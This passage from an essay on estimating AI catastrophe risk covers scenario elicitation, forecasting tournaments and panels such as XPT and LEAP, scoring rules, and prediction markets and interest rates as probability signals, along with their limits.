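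Reactor engineers had an easier task, because a reactor has known parts with known functions. They could still dismiss a possible cause of an accident too quickly. Rasmussen's team judged the risk from tsunamis negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves. In 2011, a tsunami higher than the designers had allowed for caused three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The team had studied American plants, so the accident did not refute its estimate, but the same assumption about designers had failed.

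Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term, which is the probability that the harm will happen by a path not on the list. SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity and does not claim that its lists are complete. An agency estimating total catastrophe risk could not reasonably set it to zero. It could estimate the term for ordinary incidents by checking what share of last year's cases fell outside its list, but for catastrophes it would have to guess, and the guess could easily be the largest number in the model.

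Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to lengthen the list of AI catastrophes whose probability can be estimated. One group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and losses of each, taking account of real events as they happen. The agency in charge combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and commissions another. Each round adds an event that had not been imagined before.

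Keeping the groups apart helps because writers who had to defend a probability might avoid far-fetched stories, and underwriters who had written a story might come to believe it. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears, since a vague fear has to become a definite sequence of events before anyone can estimate its probability.

The precedent for these models is an exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In the 2024 round, insurers received the street corner, time and wind speed for an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive material in Atlanta, and had to estimate their losses. They did not have to estimate the probability of the attack, which is the harder part for AI.

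An attack on a particular street corner at a particular minute is almost impossible, so the agency needs the probability of all similar attacks, without counting overlapping scenarios twice. Underwriters may also be less careful than usual. They normally lose money on claims when they underestimate a risk, but an insurer that underpriced a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity might not survive to pay any.

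Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove the uncertainty about events nobody has imagined. An agency could track how much each new scenario adds to the total risk and treat a series of very small additions as a sign that the list is nearly complete, but the additions would also be small if the scenario writers had run out of ideas.

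## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for defined events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are clear. Generalists can compete with specialists because forecasters earn authority through accurate forecasts. A standing panel is a variant in which the organisers question the same people every month or so to track how their opinions change. Either could produce a probability of catastrophe, but no participant can have a record of accuracy on that question.

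### Questions, scores and averages

As in an elicitation, the organisers first write questions that any two readers would settle the same way. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. The drawback of such precise questions is that real situations are messier, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out.

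The organisers then need a scoring rule. With p for the forecast and o for the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, so that lower is better for both rules, it is:

Logarithmic penalty = −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. If the organisers used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, someone who believed 30% would do best by reporting 0%.

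| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if not | Logarithmic penalty if the event happens | Logarithmic penalty if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The logarithmic rule separates small probabilities much more sharply when the event happens, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called the event impossible. But as long as no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who says 0% gets the best score under either rule, whatever the true risk was. Prediction markets, which reward traders with money instead of points, have a similar problem.

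Organisers usually publish a combined forecast as well. Suppose one person says 20% and another says 60%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the mean forecast of 40% scores 0.16. If it does happen, their average score is 0.40 and the mean forecast scores 0.36. The mean forecast scores 0.04 better either way, because the improvement equals the variance of the forecasts. Averaging helps when people make different errors, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares.

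Superforecasters got their name from a four-year forecasting competition that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the researchers Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers, picked out the most accurate 2% and put them in teams. Their entry beat a field of more than 25,000 forecasters, as well as intelligence analysts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* reports that combined forecasts from superforecasters scored 0.146, compared with 0.195 for regular forecasters, where lower is better. The questions covered politics and economics over fairly short periods, so the results are evidence of a general skill at judging probabilities but little evidence of skill at forecasting AI in particular.

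### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute tried to extend the method to threats to humanity with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament's 169 participants were split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts. According to the organisers' call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the questions would cover AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over periods of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more.

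Participants first forecast alone, then debated in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). They rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

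The median estimates below cover the period to 2100 and come from The Economist, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* A catastrophe meant an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

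Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because the outcome of a forecast about 2100 was not going to embarrass them. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

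A more charitable explanation of that pattern is that the forecasters think today's AI is harmless but a much more capable successor will be dangerous. Someone with that view should also give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. Until the long-range forecasts come due, both explanations predict the same answers, so the tournament cannot separate them.

The institute later tried a smaller and more intensive version with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* reports that each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. The worried participants ended up giving a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of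 those six attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three were responding more to the news and the policies they now expected than to the sceptics' arguments.

### Near-term accuracy

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes, so the institute could check whose forecasts had been more accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved by mid-2025.

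| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the four outcomes about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This exaggerates the experts' advantage, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. If the four outcomes count as one surprise, the ratio is about 3.

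Both the experts and the superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

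Individual forecasters nonetheless failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals' forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A government could therefore predict next year's test scores fairly well by extending the current trend, but global catastrophes have no trend to extend.

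The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An official body therefore has no basis in this record for preferring the experts' 12% to the superforecasters' 2.1%, or the reverse.

The finding is weaker than it looks, because thirty-eight questions, several of them related, give only a very rough measure of each person's skill. Measurement that rough can hide a real correlation. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

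### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the institute's standing panel, LEAP, which collects forecasts every month from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The panel's Wave 9 survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and produced the institute's catastrophe estimates for 2030 and 2100 quoted earlier.

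The institute's summary of Wave 9 does not give the number of respondents, but LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 of the experts and superforecasters who answered Wave 8 had also answered the first survey.

| Median expert's probability of a global AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
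|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid-progress figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that. This spread is surprisingly even, because AI that matches the best humans at everything would arrive around 2030, yet the median expert does not expect the years just after that to be much more dangerous than the years just before. An annual risk budget based on these figures could stay constant for decades, whereas the AI Futures Project's worked example places most of the danger in an 18-month race.

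The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when the institute asked without specifying a scenario. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12% by 2100, more than LEAP's median expert gives even if progress is rapid. Differences in who took part are a more likely explanation than growing optimism, because AI has advanced much faster since 2022 than the tournament's experts expected. A tournament about threats to humanity attracts people who study such threats, while LEAP recruits widely among economists and people in industry. Question format can also shift answers about probabilities this small.

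Respondents who thought a global catastrophe improbable still expected serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's estimate was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

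A standing panel also lets researchers ask the same people the same question again. In Wave 8 the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by how much they change society. The experts' average expected impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between them. A published series like this would let a government see whether an estimate of catastrophe risk was rising, even if it doubted the level. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director compared the idea to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Unlike forecasts of long-term catastrophe risk, those forecasts can be checked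 within a year or so.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since added a panel made up entirely of AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how leading models search the web, write short rationales and give new probabilities of catastrophe each week. The models also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. On ordinary questions, AI systems now forecast as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points.

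*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining problems, and a government would need these to compare policies. AI models can also find the published human estimates when they search, so an AI panel that agreed with LEAP would provide little independent support for it.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

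| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
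| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd is a member of the LEAP panel, and both of his forecasts in the table were above the panel's average, so the typical panellist missed by more. He blames his misses partly on giving too much weight to the possibility that progress would return to its slower pre-2024 pace. He had also assumed that test scores rise in a straight line, when going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. He writes that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both errors at the end of 2025.

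Some forecasts were accurate. In the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same people were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI researchers in 2016 had expected nine milestones to be reached by early 2023, and ten were. Forecasters also mostly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

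### What the errors imply for estimates of risk

The record on AI progress is relevant to one part of a catastrophe estimate, the probability that progress is rapid. Wave 9 gives a rough idea of how much that probability could change the estimate. The experts' estimate for 2030 was 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If slow and rapid progress are treated as the only possibilities, the experts' overall estimate of 0.3% implies a probability of about 24% for rapid progress. The same calculation for 2050 gives 25%.

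| Weight on rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter (implied by the experts' answers) | 0.3% | 2% |
| A half | 0.54% | 3% |
| Certain | 1% | 5% |

These figures are approximate because medians don't combine exactly like one person's probabilities and AI could progress at a pace between the two scenarios. They still suggest that correcting the panel's view of AI progress would raise its estimate about threefold at most, unless progress is even faster than in the rapid scenario, for which the panel gave no figure. Published estimates differ by a factor of about 200, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens once very capable AI exists, a question on which no group has a track record.

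The superforecasters were the most wrong about AI progress, but the 2022 tournament does not support discounting their low estimates of catastrophe for that reason, because accuracy and risk estimates were unrelated. The case for low estimates also rests partly on the views that society changes more slowly than technology and that governments react to warnings. Trends in output and employment so far support the first of these. A fairer adjustment would raise the probability of rapid progress in everyone's estimate without changing their judgements about what such progress would lead to.

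### How many questions would settle it

Resolved questions can be used to test calibration if there are enough of them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A panel trying to show that its forecasts of unlikely events are accurate has far fewer questions to work with.

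Suppose that a certain kind of event really happens 5% of the time. One forecaster says 5% and another says 1%. Each time the event happens, the odds in favour of the first forecaster are multiplied by 5, since that forecaster gave it five times the probability. Each time it doesn't happen, the odds are multiplied by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which slightly favours the wrong forecaster. On a logarithmic scale, the average gain per question is:

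0.05 × ln(5) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0805 − 0.0392 = 0.0413

This is also the average gap between the two forecasters' logarithmic penalties. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), or about 3.00, and 3.00 divided by 0.0413 is about 73, so the organisers need about 73 independent resolved questions before they can expect the record to favour the right figure by 20 to 1.

Even then, the result depends heavily on luck. If four of the 73 events happen, the odds are about 36 to 1 in favour of the right figure, but if three happen they are only 7 to 1, and the chance of four or more is almost exactly half. There is also a 2% chance that none happens, which would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong figure. Smaller probabilities take more questions to test. If the true rate is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the organisers need about 213.

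The 2022 tournament produced 38 resolved questions in three years. At that rate, reaching 73 would take about six years, and far fewer than 73 would be independent because questions about AI progress tend to be correlated. Organisers could ask about many unrelated subjects, but a government would learn less about the forecasters' skill on AI from a good record on elections and commodity prices.

### Scoring forecasts that will not resolve in time

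Since the catastrophe question can't resolve in time, researchers have looked for something else to score. One option is reciprocal scoring, in which two groups work separately on the same question and the organisers reward each person for how closely they predict the other group's median answer. If the groups can't communicate and each thinks the other is careful and well informed, the best strategy is to look for the answer that the evidence supports, because the other group will probably find it too. The organisers can pay the rewards as soon as both groups have answered.

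The conditions are hard to meet for AI catastrophe. Suppose a superforecaster believes the risk is 2% and knows that AI experts typically say 12%. If the reward depends on matching the experts, the superforecaster does best by answering 12%, so the score measures knowledge of other people's opinions. Well-known estimates such as Geoffrey Hinton's would also give both groups an obvious number to settle on without examining any evidence.

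Karger and colleagues used measures of this kind in the 2022 tournament and found that the participants most worried about AI expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. The organisers could detect this error without waiting until 2100. But someone can misjudge their colleagues and still be right about AI. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the group's view, even if the group is too complacent or too alarmed.

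A panel can also decide by vote how a question resolves. LEAP asks for the probability that more than half its members will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert says 80%. This works for a concept that nobody can measure precisely, but the answers are easy to misread. An earlier question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario of AI progress as the best match in 2030, and the institute reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises this. Someone 51% sure and someone 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose slow progress would both have answered 30%. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised its report after the criticism.

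The most promising substitute is to ask for estimates that depend on early indicators, events that should happen years before a catastrophe if one is coming. Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend that governments agree in advance on signs that would make them reassess, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Both are good indicators of how fast AI is progressing, so a government that saw them would move from the slow-progress figures in the Wave 9 table towards the rapid-progress ones.

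Short-term forecasting questions would not reconcile people who disagree about what fast progress leads to. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. The institute expected one of the best questions they found to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. This is unsurprising, because raising a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 10% would take evidence about 90 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and few test results or security incidents could be that decisive.

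Indicators are more useful for a single route to disaster. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how the risk of a human-caused epidemic would change if AI reached certain capabilities. The institute reports that 59% of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts thought that recent capabilities could multiply the risk by two to five. Most had also expected AI to cross one critical threshold in 2030 or later, but it had already done so in early 2025. Their risk estimate still applied, because it was conditional on AI crossing the threshold. Whether the risk rose by that much is still unknown, because a few years without an epidemic would be likely in either case.

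## Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Most people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 8 cents by buying at that price. A trader who thinks it is 50% expects to gain 12 cents by buying the opposite contract for 38 cents. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so it depends on how much each trader stakes as well as what each believes.

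A market price gives only an approximate probability. In November 2026, Polymarket, an exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, had a market titled *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* It showed a 65.5% chance that the AI company would be valued between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when it went public. Buying "yes" cost 68.3 cents and buying "no" cost 37.3 cents, so the prices were consistent with any probability from 62.7% to 68.3%, and Polymarket displayed the midpoint. For a valuation below $1.25 trillion, it displayed 1.5%, but the prices were consistent with anything from 0.6% to 2.4%. A regulator enforcing a 1% cap on risk could not tell from prices like these whether the risk was above or below the cap.

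### Accuracy on elections and other events

The best recent evidence comes from the 2024 US elections. People bet nearly $3.7 billion on the presidential race on Polymarket alone, according to *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025). *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market-based forecast of the national race was more accurate than every poll-based model. Kalshi, an exchange registered with the US derivatives regulator, also beat all the models in the state and Senate races. Its markets on individual House districts did worse. They ran for only six days and few people traded, so there was little money to be made by correcting a wrong price.

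Exchanges with more money were not always more accurate. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that 78% of Kalshi's markets and 67% of Polymarket's favored the correct outcome in the 2024 election cycle. PredictIt, a much smaller exchange that limits each trader's stake, did better than both. But this measure counts only whether a price favored the correct outcome, so an exchange that priced every rare event at 20% would score as well as one that priced them all at 0.1%.

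The case for markets is weaker when the alternative is a forecasting panel. In the IARPA competition that produced the superforecasters, researchers ran markets and panels side by side. The markets were more accurate than a plain average of the panellists' probabilities, but less accurate than an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, with Kalshi as its main source. How closely prices matched outcomes varied with the subject, the time left and the amount traded. Earlier studies had found versions of the favourite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely events tend to cost more than they are worth. An analyst can correct an election price by comparing past election prices with the results, but catastrophe contracts have no such history.

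### Why a contract on the catastrophe itself fails

Someone who buys a contract on human extinction can never collect the winnings, so it is worth nothing to them however likely they think extinction is. A global AI catastrophe could leave most people alive, but the exchange, the banks and the currency might not be working. Suppose a buyer thinks the catastrophe has probability q, and a dollar afterwards would be worth only a fraction v of a dollar in normal times. The most they should pay is:

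price = qv / (qv + 1 − q)

If q is 10% and v is 0.1, the price is about 1.1%, even though the traders all believe the risk is 10%.

Sceptics have a different problem, which can keep the "yes" price too high. A "no" contract on a catastrophe by 2100 pays $1 in 74 years. If savings earn 2% a year, that dollar is worth 23 cents today, so even someone certain that no catastrophe will happen has no reason to pay more than 23 cents. The "yes" price could therefore stay at 77 cents without giving any sceptic a reason to bet against it. With interest at 4%, the "yes" price of a contract ending in 2030 could stay at about 14 cents. An exchange could fix this by paying interest on the money that traders have staked, but people who correctly bet on a catastrophe would still be unable to enjoy their payout. Ordinary pricing errors would also remain, and they can be as large as the probabilities that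 matter for a cap.

### Paying the pessimist first

The usual remedy is for the person who expects no catastrophe to pay at the start, so that the other person can spend the money while the world still exists. The economist Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human values ends the world before 1 January 2030.

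The bet covers far fewer outcomes than would count as a global AI catastrophe. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, even if AI has killed 90% of the population.

The bet implies a break-even probability of doom, p. With a real discount rate r, meaning the yearly return after inflation that would make someone indifferent between money now and money later, $100 in 2017 is worth 100(1 + r)^13 by 2030. Yudkowsky repays $200 only if the world survives, so the two sides balance when:

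200(1 − p) = 100(1 + r)^13, which gives p = 1 − 100(1 + r)^13 / 200

| Real discount rate | Break-even probability of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

At a real interest rate of 2%, the bet favours Yudkowsky only if the chance of doom is above 35%. At 5%, the threshold falls to 6%. Someone who badly needed cash might take his side while thinking the risk was zero. Caplan wrote that he saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money by 2030 anyway. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

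As with any loan, the borrower might not repay. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance of default even if the world survived, his break-even probability at a 2% rate would fall from 35% to 28%. Yudkowsky also warned against reading much into his side of the bet. He had lost two large bets in 2016 and joked about using Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, with the same deadline as the 2017 bet. He says nobody else had tried to make the bet with him. Because less time remained, doubling the money implied a higher risk than in 2017. With five years left and a 2% real interest rate, for example, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 45%.

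An exchange would struggle to offer this bet to thousands of people. Exchanges make traders deposit enough money to cover their losses, but a pessimist who had to deposit the $200 would have no extra money to spend before the expected catastrophe. Without a deposit, the exchange would be making unsecured loans to people who expect never to repay them. Pessimists could instead pledge a house and go on living in it, but that would be an ordinary mortgage. Some economists have looked for a forecast in interest rates, the price of such loans.

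### Inferring risk from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, then developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save. Either way, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract money. In standard theory, the real interest rate is roughly:

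r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly probability of extinction.

In their post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely in that period, or they were badly underestimating its likelihood. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which favours the second explanation. But it has not yet caused the surge in growth that would raise interest rates, so investors may still be right about the economy.

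Even if investors were perfectly informed, interest rates would be a poor measure of catastrophe risk. A rise of one percentage point could come from an extra 1% a year of extinction risk or, if γ is 1, from an extra 1% of growth. Rates would also respond little to the risks that most experts report. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a global AI catastrophe at about 0.2% a year if progress is rapid. Even if every such catastrophe meant extinction, that would add only 0.2 points to the interest rate, which changes by more than that for many other reasons. A risk of 1% a month, the cap that the AI Futures Project suggests for each company, would cause an obvious rise of about 12 points, but only if investors believed in it.

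The theory may also misdescribe how people behave. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods, such as cures for diseases, people may want to save more to afford them. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely may still save for retirement, because money only matters to them if they survive.

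### What the platforms list

People often group Metaculus with prediction markets, but its users submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy instead of trading. This avoids the problem of uncollectable winnings, though users still cannot earn a good score for correctly predicting extinction. A long-running series of Metaculus questions covers whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100, and whether AI would be the cause.

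Manifold users trade with play money. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* asks whether Yudkowsky would then admit he was wrong. The question resolves "yes" only if he makes a clear public statement within 24 months of the economy first becoming mostly automated. If every human dies in that period, it resolves "N/A", which cancels the trades. The price therefore applies only to futures in which people survive.

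Polymarket traders bet real money, mostly on companies and near-term events. On 10 October 2026 they put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing its AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). The market on Anthropic's valuation had attracted $319,365 in trades by November, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount bet on the 2024 presidential race.

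A contract on a pause avoids the payout problem, because the winners can collect within weeks. But the probability of a pause is a poor guide to the probability of catastrophe. A company might pause because its tests had found something alarming, because a government had ordered it to, or because it wanted to reassure the public. A pause would also lower the risk, so a rising price could mean that catastrophe had become more likely or less likely.

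Contracts on smaller disasters have clearer implications, but converting their prices into a catastrophe estimate requires an assumption nobody can check about how much rarer events become as the death toll rises. Suppose traders give a 60% chance that AI will cause at least one event with 50 or more deaths by 2050. A global catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, about 16 million times as many. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes events a third as frequent, the implied chance of the catastrophe is about 0.03%. If it makes them two-thirds as frequent, the chance is about 5%. The gap between these two results is nearly as wide as the gap between published estimates of the risk.

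Bettors can also bet on economic output, which statisticians already measure. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky can win $5,000 if world output reaches at least four times a baseline level. He expects AI to change the economy dramatically but has not decided whether the change will be good or bad, so output could settle the bet without showing which it was.

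### Conditional markets

In a conditional market, the exchange cancels all trades unless a stated condition is met. A government that compared the price of an AI disaster with and without a treaty would not be measuring the treaty's effect. Suppose a treaty halves the risk in every situation, from 10% to 5% after a serious AI accident and from 1% to 0.5% in calm times. If the government signs only after an accident, well-informed traders will price the disaster at 5% with a treaty and 1% without one, so the treaty will appear to raise the risk fivefold.

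Governments could avoid this by deciding at random whether to sign, but no government would do that with such an important treaty. The contract would also have to cover a disaster small enough that the winners could still collect.

A comment on Caplan's 2017 post describes a private bet with a similar condition. A reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if someone built an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to profit if he thought that outcome had less than a 1% chance. He could think so because he expects such an AI to destroy the world, or because he doubts anyone will build one while the reader can still collect.

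### Manipulation and inside information

In most markets, manipulation is expensive because well-informed traders make money from it. If someone pushes a price too low, others buy the cheap contracts and profit when the event happens. This defence largely disappears with a catastrophe contract, because the buyers would profit only if the catastrophe happened. Suppose informed traders think the risk is 2%, and an AI company pushes the price to 0.5% by selling 10 million contracts at half a cent each. The company has to deposit about $10 million, but it only has to pay if the catastrophe happens. Its expected loss is 1.5 cents a contract, or $150,000. That would be a very cheap way for a company worth over a trillion dollars to stay under a 1% cap.

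Limits on each trader's stake would make this harder. PredictIt's accuracy in 2024 is consistent with such limits stopping a few large traders from dominating prices, but *Price as Focal Point* cautions that PredictIt differs from the other exchanges in many other ways. Limits work only if the exchange knows who is trading. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that US exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027.

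Insider trading is harder to judge. Employees of AI companies learn about test results, security incidents and release dates before anyone else. If they trade on this knowledge, prices become more accurate, as a government would want. But an employee who bets on an accident profits if it happens, and has a reason to keep quiet about the danger until they have finished buying. Prices can also reveal information that a government wants to keep secret. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes this happening through rampant insider trading.

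### The Policy Analysis Market and US law

The US government tried to set up an official market on political violence in 2003. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded contracts about political and military developments in the Middle East. In July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked it as a way to bet on terrorism and assassination, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before it opened. The senators objected to the trading itself, so evidence that the prices would be accurate would probably not have prevented the cancellation.

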